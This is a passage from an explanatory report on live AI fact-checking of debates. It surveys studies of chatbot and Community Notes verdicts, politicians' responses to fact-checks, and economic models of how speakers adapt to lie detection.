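| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
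| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

On true headlines, a wrong verdict did about as much harm as a right one did good, so a chatbot that always said "true" or "false" would have to be right more than half the time to help. GPT-5.1 was right well over half the time. ChatGPT 3.5 fell short on its definite answers, with three right and four wrong. The newer model probably helped people mainly because it was right more often, since people still believed it when it was wrong.

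In DeVerna's experiment, uncertain verdicts made people more likely to believe false headlines, whereas in this study "unverifiable" made them trust false headlines less. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT 3.5 often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information, which can sound like mild support. "Unverifiable" suggests that the chatbot searched the web for evidence and found none. If so, a live system that shows "not covered" may cast doubt on a claim, even though the label is only meant to withhold judgement.

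The chatbots' political lean made little difference. Trust in true headlines rose somewhat less when both the chatbot and the headline were politically distant from the participant, but there was no such pattern for false headlines.

These results probably overstate how well a live system would work. Participants had to talk to the chatbot before rating a headline again, and no group rated the headlines twice without it, so some people may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it. The researchers also told the chatbots to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and the false headlines came from such sites. A new claim in a debate would have no published fact-check to cite.

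In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand also found that chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. The effects on their 1,592 American participants were about as large as those of professional fact-checks in earlier research. However, Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity, another AI tool. A live system's brand could therefore affect who accepts its verdicts.

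However, people may not learn to judge claims for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found no lasting improvement in that skill. Viewers who get used to on-screen verdicts may be no better at spotting a falsehood when the verdicts are missing.

### How reliable chatbots are on real posts

People already use chatbots as fact-checkers on a large scale. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, their ratings agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

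The researchers also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* cites a September 2026 version of the paper, which used 188 posts for this test. There, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

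By this measure, Grok-3's ratings were about as close to a professional's as another professional's were. That is good for a free service that answers in a minute, but the posts were also hard to rate. The professionals disagreed on about four in ten, so a single confident verdict may hide a real dispute. Agreement also doesn't show that a rating was right. Somebody had chosen to question each of these posts, so agreement would probably be higher on simple claims.

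Readers often can't check Grok's reasoning. In *Fact-check?*, 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, and 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The rest gave a verdict without evidence.

When chatbots answer correctly, they often rely on human fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how X users asked Grok about images from that year's conflict in the Middle East. Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material, but at other times it answered correctly and cited professionals, including the fact-checking organisation Factnameh. Full Fact tested chatbots on some AI-generated images of Earth after publishing an article about them. Grok and one Gemini model correctly identified the images as AI-generated, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong.

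### AI-written Community Notes

X has also combined the two approaches by letting AI write notes while people decide which to show. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed this division of labour in June, and the first AI writer started that September. AI-written notes made up about 11% of the notes X showed in December 2025 and 18% in early January, according to Indicator. By June 2026, a single AI writer accounted for 52%.

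That writer, the Community Writer, comes from the team that runs Community Notes. Miller and colleagues, who are on the team, describe how it works. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that look weak or poorly sourced. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated notes.

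The number of notes X showed each day rose by 86% from the launch of AI writing to September 2026. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had only AI-written notes, so AI seems to be covering posts that people would have missed. But some human contributors may have stopped writing notes because AI now writes them. Indicator reports that note writing, requests and ratings had already fallen in the three months after Grok became available on X.

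The best independent test is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's own AI writer published 1,614 notes on real posts on X. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from X's contributors.

X showed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. This comparison is unfair to the AI, which received a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and X's scoring method holds back notes with few ratings.

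Individual ratings, by contrast, favored the AI notes. Politically moderate raters scored them about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes. Raters on the left and right also preferred the AI notes on average, though the advantage was smaller on the right. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher. Raters tended to find them more neutral and better sourced. The advantage was clear on health claims but small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

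A helpful rating isn't proof of accuracy, since most raters won't have researched the claim themselves. A study that Miller and colleagues cite offers some reassurance, having found 97% of a sample of older notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But the Community Writer is designed to pick posts on which raters are likely to approve a note, so a false claim that splits raters along party lines may never get a note. Such claims are common in election debates.

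Human approval also limits the system's speed. When the Community Writer and another writer both propose a note on a post, the Community Writer submits first 60% of the time. However, half the posts in its largest feed are more than three hours old when they arrive, and X can't show a note until it has about ten ratings. A broadcaster could copy the idea with a panel of raters from different parties, but the raters would need time to read each note and its sources.

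### From posts to speech

Suppose Cole's claim that burglaries fell by 20% is false. In an online post, the claim stays on the screen next to its label, so readers can compare the two, open the source and reread both. In a debate, viewers have to remember what Cole said while they read the verdict, and Reyes may already be answering. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could also question the chatbot for as long as they liked, which television viewers can't do. Live verdicts will therefore probably change beliefs less than the label experiments suggest, especially when the reason for a verdict takes more than a few words to explain.

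A label can also reach people before they have taken in a post. It can even keep them from seeing the post by discouraging others from sharing it, which accounted for part of the benefit in Slaughter and colleagues' study. Everyone watching the debate has already heard Cole's claim when the verdict appears. This matters less for belief, since the experiments on timing suggest that a correction can be effective after people have heard a claim. But the broadcast has no equivalent of the 46.1% cut in later reposts.

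Cole can't delete his sentence either, though he can correct himself aloud. The platform studies measured deletion, which is private and takes one click. Admitting a mistake in front of an opponent is much harder for a politician, so we can't use the 103% rise in the odds of deletion to predict how often speakers would take back a claim.

The platform results apply much more directly to what happens after the debate. If a supporter posts a 15-second clip of Cole's claim, the clip can carry a label and spread more slowly, and the supporter can delete it. A live system could help even if few viewers read its verdicts, because the evidence would be ready when the clip appeared. Notes on X typically appear after most of the reposts. Drafting a note during the debate could save several hours, though raters would still have to approve it.

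The side effects may be worse in a debate than on a platform. Debate viewers know that the checker is listening to everything, so they have more reason than people scrolling through a feed to think that an unmarked claim has passed the check. Some of Duke's test viewers assumed this. A "supported" label on true claims would reduce the problem, as "Verified" tags did for headlines.

Wrong verdicts are also harder to undo on live television. X can remove a note when its ratings change, and people who see the post later won't see the mistake. A wrong verdict during a broadcast reaches the whole audience at once, and a correction ten minutes later reaches only those still watching.

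## What speakers do when they know they will be checked

Suppose the organisers of the next Eastmere debate announce that software will check every claim and show the verdicts on a screen behind the candidates. Mayor Cole had planned to say that burglaries fell by 20%. He could look up the figure beforehand and get it right. He could leave burglaries out, or say only that "Eastmere is turning a corner", which nobody can check. Or he could use the 20% anyway and call the software biased when it contradicts him.

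The first three responses (being more accurate, making fewer statements and making vaguer ones) would all reduce the number of false claims, so counting false claims can't show which one occurred. Only the first gives voters a true figure. In the fourth response, defiance, the speaker sticks to the false claim.

The best evidence on how speakers respond to fact-checking is about politicians and fact-checks published after they spoke. Nobody has run a comparable study with live verdicts.

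### A warning by post

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether a warning alone would change what politicians say. They took 1,169 state legislators from nine US states where PolitiFact had a local affiliate and randomly divided them into three groups of about 390.

One group of legislators received three letters between August and October 2012, shortly before an election. The letters reminded them that PolitiFact was operating in their state, described what a bad rating could do to their reputation and chances of re-election, and included two examples of its worst rating, "pants on fire". A second group received placebo letters, which mentioned a study of politicians' accuracy but did not mention fact-checking. The third group received nothing. The placebo letters were meant to separate the effect of the threat of fact-checking from the effect of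 feeling watched.

Nyhan and Reifler couldn't check everything the legislators said, so they counted the legislators whom PolitiFact or the media publicly faulted before election day. The placebo and control groups didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Outcome | Warned | Not warned | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 0.125 |
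| Accuracy questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 0.042 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 0.028 |

The warning seems to have halved the risk of public criticism, but this result rests on very few cases. If six more of the warned legislators had been caught, the difference would have vanished. The p-values are also one-sided, meaning the test looked only for a decrease. A two-sided test would roughly double them, and even the combined result would then narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, noted that the effect on fact-checkers' own ratings was not statistically significant.

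The warned legislators don't seem to have spoken less. They appeared in about as many news articles as the others, and their websites had about as many pages. But they may have made fewer specific claims, as Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge. The study had no way to detect this, so it could not distinguish a legislator who replaced a false figure with a slogan from one who replaced it with a true figure.

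Of the research on politicians, this experiment most closely resembles announcing in advance that a debate will be checked. However, the legislators had weeks to adjust what they said, and the letters explicitly described the threat to their careers. The legislators may have disliked that warning, since only 21% returned an enclosed postcard to acknowledge the letter, compared with 34% of the placebo group.

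### A published verdict

Mattozzi and colleagues were able to look for vaguer speech because they collected politicians' statements directly. They followed 55 mid-ranking Italian members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021, working with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checking organisation. In each of the ten middle weeks, they followed the same procedure:

1. They gathered the 55 politicians' statements from Italy's main news agencies.
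2. Software picked out the checkable statements, and Pagella Politica identified the incorrect ones.
3. The researchers randomly drew one politician from those who had made an incorrect statement, then one of that politician's incorrect statements.
4. On the following Monday, Pagella Politica published a fact-check of it and tagged the politician on Twitter.

Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio never drew the same politician twice, so ten politicians received a published check and 45 didn't. In slides about the study, they give the example of an MP named Rampelli, who said the Alitalia brand was worth a billion euros. Pagella Politica rated this mostly false because estimates were around €50–70 million.

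The random draw matters because fact-checkers normally choose newsworthy statements, and a politician who makes news one week might behave differently the next, with or without a fact-check. The researchers also ran video advertisements about each check on websites and social media, aimed at the area around parliament, so that the other politicians would know about it. The study therefore compared politicians who had been caught with politicians who knew they could be caught.

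Mattozzi and colleagues measured the effect with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a checked politician's statements with the change among politicians who had not been checked by then:

$$Y_{hit} = \beta D_{hit} + \delta_{hi} + \delta_{ht} + \varepsilon_{hit}$$

*Y* is the number of incorrect statements that politician *i* made in week *t*, and *h* identifies one of the ten comparisons, each built around one checked politician. *D* is 1 for that politician from the week of the check onwards, and 0 otherwise. The two *δ* terms account for lasting differences between politicians and for anything that affected all of them in a given week, and *ε* is random variation. *β* is the estimated effect of the check. For example, if a checked politician went from 1.0 to 0.5 incorrect statements a week while the others went from 0.2 to 0.1, *β* would be −0.4.

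The table shows the results for the ten checked politicians.

| Statements per week | Average before | Estimated effect | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 | Yes |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 | No |
| All checkable | 1.73 | −0.42 | No |
| All statements | 52.2 | −6.5 | No (only at 10%) |

The number of incorrect statements fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the weekly numbers normally vary), and the effect lasted for up to eight weeks. The number of correct statements hardly changed, so the politicians were not replacing false claims with true ones. The total number of statements fell by about a seventh of a standard deviation, or roughly one statement in eight.

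Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that politicians also became more ambiguous, because a larger share of their statements was unverifiable. The averages in the table suggest that this change was very small. The unverifiable share would have risen from about 96.7% to 97.1%, while the number of unverifiable statements would have fallen by about six a week. The ten politicians therefore seem to have made fewer statements of both kinds, with checkable claims falling by 24% and unverifiable ones by 12%. The evidence that they became vaguer would be stronger if the number of unverifiable statements had risen.

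A pilot study in autumn 2020 found a clearer shift away from checkable claims. According to the slides by Mattozzi and colleagues, checked politicians made about 0.8 fewer checkable statements a week, down from an average of 1.87, a statistically significant drop. Incorrect statements fell by 0.4, so about half of the missing claims would have been correct. Fact-checks may therefore sometimes discourage true claims too, though the main study found no sign of this.

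#### Would they have improved anyway?

The politicians entered the draw just after making an incorrect statement. Someone who has had an unusually bad week will probably do better the next week, whether or not anyone publishes a fact-check. This regression to the mean could produce a fall in incorrect statements that looks like an effect of the check.

To test for regression to the mean, Mattozzi and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,100 times, pretending that the checks had gone to politicians who were in the same draws but weren't picked. Incorrect statements fell in these cases too, so some regression to the mean was probably at work. But the real effect was more than twice the average fictional one, and none of the 1,100 was larger. When the researchers measured the effect within the group eligible for each draw, it shrank from 0.38 fewer incorrect statements a week to 0.27, which is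 probably the fairer estimate.

The small number of checked politicians is still a problem because one or two unusual ones among the ten could strongly affect the average. Nine of the ten were populists by the study's definition, compared with 56% of the others, and they were already making far more incorrect statements. The pilot and a separate observational sample had results in the same direction, but even with those included, only 20 politicians had received a negative check.

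#### Why being caught might matter

The politicians who had already received a negative check in the previous year responded at least as strongly as those who hadn't, and a check didn't make a politician's party colleagues more careful. The reaction therefore doesn't look like simple learning from honest mistakes. Mattozzi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that each further exposure harms a politician more than the last, through lost voters, lost promotions or damaged self-respect. In three studies about abortion, *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) did find that fact-checks worsened people's attitudes towards political figures who had spread misinformation.

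It is hard to predict from this how politicians would react to live checking, because these politicians rarely received published checks. Only 11 of the 55 had ever received more than one negative check, and the median gap between those checks was 98 days. LiveFC disputed 205 of Trump's claims in a single debate. Live checking could be a powerful deterrent if each exposure does hurt a politician more than the last, but candidates who all receive dozens of "contradicted" labels a night may not be embarrassed by another.

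A member of parliament can skip an interview or issue fewer press releases, but a debate candidate with two minutes to answer a question has to fill them. A candidate who wants to avoid checkable claims will probably use the time for opinions, promises or attacks. So while the Italian politicians made fewer statements overall, debaters could become vaguer instead.

### Prepared lines and quick replies

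Politicians may also find it harder to be accurate in a debate than in a prepared speech. *Fact-checking, reputation and political falsehoods in Italy and the US* analysed 6,003 American statements rated by PolitiFact and 1,668 Italian ones rated by Pagella Politica. It classed advertisements, press releases, tweets and set speeches as scripted, and debates and interviews as interactive.

Other things being equal, scripted statements were 3.2 percentage points less likely to be rated false in the United States and 1.8 points less likely in Italy. Statements were also less likely to be rated false when numbers made up a larger share of their words, by 4.2 points in the United States and 0.5 points in Italy for each one-standard-deviation increase in that share.

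The study's explanation for the first result is that a falsehood in a prepared text looks deliberate, while a debater can call it a slip. A simpler explanation is that someone has time to check a script. Either way, live checking would probably improve rehearsed lines more than spontaneous replies. A candidate can correct a planned statistic the day before, but can't look up a new one while an opponent is talking.

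If candidates became vaguer and dropped figures to avoid the checker, the debate would lose a type of claim that was found to be accurate more often. Figures are also easier to test, which may be one reason politicians take more care with them.

Falsehoods also became more common as elections approached. A statement made a year closer to an election was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to be rated false in the United States and 0.8 points more likely in Italy. The study suggests that politicians take more risks when a check may come too late to affect the vote. A live verdict would remove that delay, but politicians would still gain more from persuading voters just before an election.

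These are correlations among statements that fact-checkers chose because they seemed doubtful and newsworthy, so they don't show how often politicians say false things in general. If fact-checkers choose statements differently for debates than for speeches, that could explain some of the gap between scripted and interactive statements.

### Defiance and using the verdict as a weapon

Some politicians repeat a claim after a fact-checker has rejected it. The slides by Mattozzi and colleagues quote an estimate by Dobbs, who founded the Washington Post's fact-checking column. In his experience, candidates rarely admitted a mistake, and they stopped repeating the falsehood in perhaps 20–30% of cases. This is one journalist's impression, and it is less encouraging than the results of the Italian experiment.

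*One in four* (Salaverría, 2024) reports that politicians rarely repeat their own falsehoods, but that other members of their parties keep repeating them. This fits the Italian finding that politicians didn't change their behaviour when a colleague was caught. A live checker therefore needs to compare a claim with earlier statements by the speaker's allies as well as by the speaker.

The American Press Institute used selected cases and more than a dozen conversations with people in politics and journalism to study how US campaigns adapt to fact-checking. It found signs that campaigns had become more careful. Staff gathered evidence for statements in advance, and Jeb Bush and Rick Perry both joked or complained about being "PolitiFacted". But campaigns ignored the fact-checkers when a correction threatened a central message, and one person who made political advertisements said, "we're not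 going to let fact-checkers write our ads anymore."

Politicians also used fact-checks against each other. In 2013 and 2014, members of Congress cited them 80 times in speeches and debates to support their own arguments or challenge an opponent's. They disputed the findings only three times. Some campaigns misrepresented a fact-check's conclusions.

This would be easier with live verdicts. If "contradicted" appears while Cole is speaking, Reyes can point to the screen in her next answer, before anyone has read the evidence. A wrong verdict would then become part of the debate. Cole could attack the checker just as quickly, and he might have good reason to if he had seen it make mistakes before.

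### People who aren't politicians

People may also use live checkers on colleagues, patients and friends, who have less practice at public speaking and usually no career reason to mislead anyone. Most of the relevant research is about recording or evaluation by AI, not fact-checking.

The most useful experiments asked groups of people on Zoom to invent ideas for a theme park. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, told some groups that an AI was monitoring and evaluating them in real time, and others that a research assistant was. After a few minutes, every group heard that it wasn't producing enough ideas. In both experiments, with 157 and 117 participants, people who were told an AI was monitoring them performed worse and criticised the monitoring more. In the second, they also reported feeling less free to act as they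 chose.

These experiments compared two kinds of monitoring, so they don't show how people would have performed with none. They also measured ideas, not factual claims. Still, they suggest that an AI checker could inhibit people more than a human one. In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre, and the difference was smaller when the monitoring was meant to help workers develop than when it was meant to judge them. By the same logic, a private alert to the speaker may provoke less resistance than a public verdict.

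*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI is assessing them, because they believe it values analytical qualities. The research mainly concerned selecting candidates for jobs or courses, but a speaker being fact-checked might similarly add figures or copy the wording of official statistics to earn a "supported" label. This could make speech more precise without making the overall argument any fairer.

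#### Caution and self-censorship

In interviews and diaries, people describe holding back when a machine keeps their words. In *All of the White People Went First* (2022), many people said they felt more self-conscious in recorded video meetings, and recording reduced participation among some marginalised groups. Some people used camera settings or text chat to limit how much of them appeared in the recording. *I, Robot?* (2025) is a first-person account of using an AI speech aid that stored the user's words. Within two weeks, the writer was avoiding certain words and phrases without meaning to, and once switched to an ordinary notes app to complain about a neighbour. The account covers only one person, but it suggests that storing people's words can inhibit their speech even when nobody is judging it.

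Medicine offers a larger example, because many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to appointments and draft the notes. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area and observed five of them at work. Seven of the doctors described patients who set conditions on what they would disclose. But ten said the scribe helped patients understand more, because doctors had to explain their reasoning aloud for the software to record it.

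The same AI scribe can therefore make one person more guarded and another more explicit, depending on what each has to gain. The doctors wanted complete notes, while some patients worried about what would go into their records. However, the study relied on doctors' accounts and didn't compare what patients said with and without a scribe. According to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, early evidence suggests that patients tend to trust clinicians who use AI scribes.

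#### Correction in meetings

In workplace meetings, people may fear being corrected in front of their colleagues more than being recorded. *Are We On Track?* (2025) tested an AI that interrupted meetings to ask whether the discussion was still serving its goals. Six of 11 participants feared that the AI would judge them and call them out for straying off topic, which could make them less confident about sharing ideas.

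*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent of the same name that joins Zoom meetings and corrects factual errors aloud. The 23 participants discussed research papers in groups of two or three. The agent checked what they said against the paper and waited briefly in case they corrected themselves. If they didn't, it spoke up and cited the page. Of the 164 corrections and answers it prepared, 163 were at least partly right.

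Being corrected was uncomfortable even when the correction was accurate. One participant described being corrected "over and over" as "a little embarrassing", and Oh and colleagues discuss correction as a social threat. Ten participants preferred a version of the AI that raised a virtual hand and waited for permission to speak, five preferred one that spoke directly, and eight said it depended. A researcher had planted most of the errors in the sessions, so the person being corrected often had little to be embarrassed about.

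The hand-raising version showed its answer on the screen while it waited to speak, and in ten cases someone read the answer and stated the fact first. A live checker could similarly warn speakers privately and give them a few seconds to correct themselves before the public sees a verdict. Ten cases are too few to show how often this would work, and a politician in front of an opponent would have less reason to correct themselves.

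### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned speakers to live fact-checking or no checking and then compared what they said. Oh and colleagues measured whether Jarvis intervened correctly and how people rated it, but not whether those people then spoke less or became vaguer. The trials of Squash, LiveFC and Verum Signal measured what the software did, but not how speakers responded.

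A town council would be a good place for such an experiment. Researchers could randomly choose which of its meetings had a public display, then give the transcripts to fact-checkers who didn't know which meetings had one. They would need to count true, false and unverifiable statements per minute, because counting only false ones wouldn't show which of three responses had caused a fall. The experiment would also have to run for months, because speakers may be careful at first and later learn which claims the software misses. A theoretical model of persuasion with lie detection also gives reason to doubt that better checking always reduces lying.

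The effect of wrong verdicts on speakers is also unknown. The Italian politicians had all made statements that a professional organisation judged incorrect. A live system will sometimes contradict people who are right. A councillor who gives the correct budget figure and sees "contradicted" on the screen may leave out figures next time.

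## Why better detection need not mean fewer false claims

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) shows that speakers don't always lie less when a checker catches more of their lies. In the paper's mathematical model, a speaker may respond to a better checker by lying more, and the audience may end up no better off than it was with no checker.

### Why a speaker might lie more

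Suppose Mayor Cole wants to rebuild all 100 of Eastmere's schools. Inspectors have found 30 of them unsafe, but only Cole knows which. He publicly calls each school "safe" or "unsafe", and voters approve rebuilding it if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being unsafe. If Cole said nothing, they would put the chance at 30% and reject every project.

If Cole told the truth, he would get 30 new schools. He can get more by also calling some safe schools unsafe, as long as at least half of the schools he calls unsafe really are. So he lies about 30 of the 70 safe schools. Voters know how often he lies, but they still approve all 60 new schools.

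With a checker that flags 30% of lies and never flags a true statement, 9 of Cole's lies would be caught and 21 missed if he still told 30. An unflagged "unsafe" would then be true 30 times out of 51, or 59% of the time. Cole needs only 50%, so he can lie more. If he tells about 43 lies, the checker catches 13, the other 30 go unflagged, and voters again approve 60 projects.

In general, voters act on an unflagged claim if

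$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + (1-\mu)\,x\,(1-q)} \ge t$$

Here *μ* is the share of schools that are unsafe, *t* is how sure voters need to be, *q* is the share of lies that the checker flags, and *x* is the probability that Cole lies about a safe school. The fraction is the chance that an unflagged "unsafe" is true. Cole wants *x* to be as high as possible, so he makes the two sides equal:

$$x = \frac{\mu(1-t)}{t(1-\mu)(1-q)}$$

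As *q* rises, so does *x*. With *μ* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, the share of safe schools Cole lies about rises from 43% with no checker to 61% when the checker catches 30% of lies. His chance of persuading voters is *μ* + (1 − *μ*)*x*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *μ*/*t*, or 60%, regardless of *q*.

| Lies the checker catches | Lies told | Lies flagged | Lies that get through | Schools rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
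| 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 30% | 43 | 13 | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 57% | 70 | 40 | 30 | 60 |

Voters make 30 mistakes in every row, the same number they would make if they ignored Cole and rebuilt nothing. A broadcaster that judged the checker by the number of lies it flagged would see steady improvement, even though voters gained nothing.

At a detection rate of about 57%, Cole is already lying about every safe school. He can't make up for further improvements by lying about more of them, so above that rate a better checker helps voters.

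Strangely, Cole's best strategy then includes calling some unsafe schools safe. If the checker flags that lie, voters learn that the school is unsafe and approve the project. If it doesn't, they remain unsure enough to approve it anyway. When the checker catches 80% of lies, Cole lies about roughly 67 of the safe schools and 17 of the unsafe ones, according to the paper's formulas. Voters approve 47 projects and make only 17 mistakes.

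The example shows why counting false claims is a poor way to judge a checker. Cole makes about 84 false statements, nearly three times as many as without a checker, but voters make far fewer mistakes. A real mayor is unlikely to try Cole's strategy, and it gains Cole fewer than three schools compared with calling every school unsafe.

The opposite can happen if Cole can be vague. Min and Ederer also consider a speaker who can make statements that are never false, such as "this school deserves a hard look". Cole can say this about all 30 unsafe schools and 30 of the safe ones, and truthfully call the other 40 safe. Voters approve 60 projects, as before, and even a perfect checker finds nothing to flag. False claims have fallen to zero, but voters still make 30 mistakes. So the Italian politicians who made fewer incorrect statements after a fact-check, but no more correct ones, may not have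 left voters better informed.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Cole's strategy works only if he decides how often to lie before he reads the inspection reports, and voters trust him to stick to that rate. Otherwise he would be tempted to call every school unsafe, and voters would stop believing him. Politicians can't commit to a rate in this way, although a long public record may have a similar effect.

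Min and Ederer therefore also study a speaker whose commitment holds only some of the time. In one of their examples, a third of the schools would be unsafe and Cole would keep to his plan one time in three. By their formulas, voters make the right decision 67% of the time without a checker. That figure rises to 75% as the detection rate approaches 25%, then drops back to 67% and stays there until the detection rate passes 50%.

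The drop happens because a checker also makes the claims it doesn't flag more credible. Below 25%, voters don't believe Cole even when he passes the check. His best hope is to call unsafe schools safe and be exposed, which gives voters some reliable information. Above 25%, voters believe an unflagged "unsafe" enough to act on it, so Cole can use it to mislead them, and a mediocre checker can leave them worse off than a poor one.

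The main model also assumes that the checker never flags a true statement. When Min and Ederer allow a small rate of false alarms, a weak checker does hurt the speaker, but it still doesn't help the audience. If the checker in the first example flagged 30% of lies and 5% of true statements, Cole would get 57 schools instead of 60. Voters would make the same number of mistakes, because some of the projects they rejected would be for schools that really were unsafe.

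Voters in the model also reason perfectly. They know how often Cole lies and how often the checker catches him, and they work out what a missing flag means. Some of Duke's test viewers assumed that unmarked statements were true. If Eastmere's voters assumed this too, Cole would call every school unsafe, and they would make 70 mistakes without a checker. A checker that caught 30% of his lies would cut this to 49. Credulous voters benefit from even a weak checker, but they make more mistakes than the model's voters until it catches 57% of lies.

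For a debate, the model's most important assumption is probably that Cole doesn't mind being caught. A flag changes what voters think about one school and nothing else. *Fact Checking Increases Fake News*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that voters in the model can't punish a liar, and that the results could be more hopeful if they could. Min and Ederer acknowledge that a penalty for being caught would largely work against their result.

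Donald Trump's rate of false claims rose during his first presidency, while fact-checkers and the media were paying more attention to them. George Santos kept lying to Congress and the media after journalists had exposed him. These cases show that exposure doesn't always stop a politician from lying, but not that checking caused more lies. Much else changed during Trump's presidency, and fact-checkers may have had more to check because he was lying more.

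There is also experimental evidence that checking reduces misinformation. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Moderating (Mis)information* describes an experiment in which participants shared information in groups. Sometimes they could pay to check one another's posts, sometimes the platform checked posts at random, and sometimes both. All three arrangements reduced misinformation, and the combination reduced it most. Automatically checking offenders for two more rounds had no effect beyond that of the flag. Together with the fall in criticism among the warned US legislators, this suggests that people don't usually respond to checking by lying more. Min and Ederer's model is more useful as a warning that checking can fail, and that a fall in false claims is not enough to show it has worked.

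### When detection supports honesty

Other models predict more honesty. In what economists call cheap talk, speakers decide what to say after learning the truth, without committing in advance, and face no penalty for lying. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) summarises two models that add a lie detector to cheap talk.

In Balbuzanov's 2019 model, the speaker and the audience want partly the same thing. If the speaker wants to exaggerate only slightly and the detector catches an intermediate share of lies, complete honesty can be a stable outcome. Cole and the voters have no such common interest, because he wants every school rebuilt whatever its condition.

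In a 2018 model, Dziuda and Salas find partial honesty even when speaker and audience have no common interest. The result depends on the truth being a matter of degree. Suppose burglaries in Eastmere could have fallen by anything from 0% to 20%, and Cole always wants voters to believe in the largest possible fall. If the true figure is 1%, he has little to lose by lying, so he claims something close to 20%. If it is 10%, admitting it is safer. Voters would learn from a flag only that he had lied, and since they expect lies mainly from mayors with terrible results, they would assume that burglaries had hardly fallen at all.

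A cheap-talk model can have many stable outcomes, and Dziuda and Salas reach a single prediction only by adding assumptions about how audiences interpret unexpected statements. It is also unclear whether a cheap-talk model or a commitment model fits a debate better. A candidate answering a surprise question chooses each sentence knowing the facts, as in cheap talk, while a slogan a party has planned and repeated for months is closer to a commitment.

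In Sadakane and Tam's own model, the audience decides whether to pay for a check. Speakers with the best results make precise, true claims, and those with the worst results imitate them. Speakers in the middle make vague but true claims, which the audience never checks because checking them isn't worth the cost. The value of what the audience learns from checking equals the cost of checking, so the audience gains only from the lies that checking deters.

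A checker may deter lying more if it withholds the true figure. If it reveals the figure, a liar who gets caught ends up no worse off than if he had told the truth, so he has nothing to lose by lying. If it says only "contradicted", voters may suspect the worst. Sadakane and Tam find that the audience does better with the bare verdict if both kinds of check cost the same. But politicians caught lying often lose something else too, such as a reputation for honesty, so hiding the figure may not be necessary. In the label experiments, people also trusted explanations more than bare flags.

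### Passing the check

A speaker can mislead an audience without saying anything false. A lawyer once asked the film producer Samuel Bronston, under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. He did not mention that he had also had a personal account for nearly five years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true. A live checker with the company's records would have marked his answer "supported".

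Punishing only literal falsehoods can leave an audience less informed. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models a speaker whose language doesn't fit the facts perfectly, as when a job applicant has to describe ability by listing grades. A heavier penalty for untrue wording reduces exaggeration, but it makes the speaker stick to the standard wording even where it describes the facts badly. A heavier penalty for misleading people makes the message more informative. The speaker also exaggerates more, but the audience expects this and allows for it.

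This example assumes that the speaker knows the facts exactly and that the flaws in the language vary as much as the facts do. If the only penalty is for untrue wording, the model's equations imply that a message removes half of the audience's uncertainty. Adding an equally weighted penalty for misleading people raises this to 72%, but also increases the average exaggeration by about a quarter. A fact-checker who judges only the wording applies only the first penalty. Applying the second requires judging what listeners believed, which is much harder to do within seconds.

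In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) tested how people adapt when a lie can later hurt them. In their experiment, a "project manager" privately saw three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. The manager earned far more if the investor invested. The computer then revealed one card at random, and the investment succeeded if that card showed a star.

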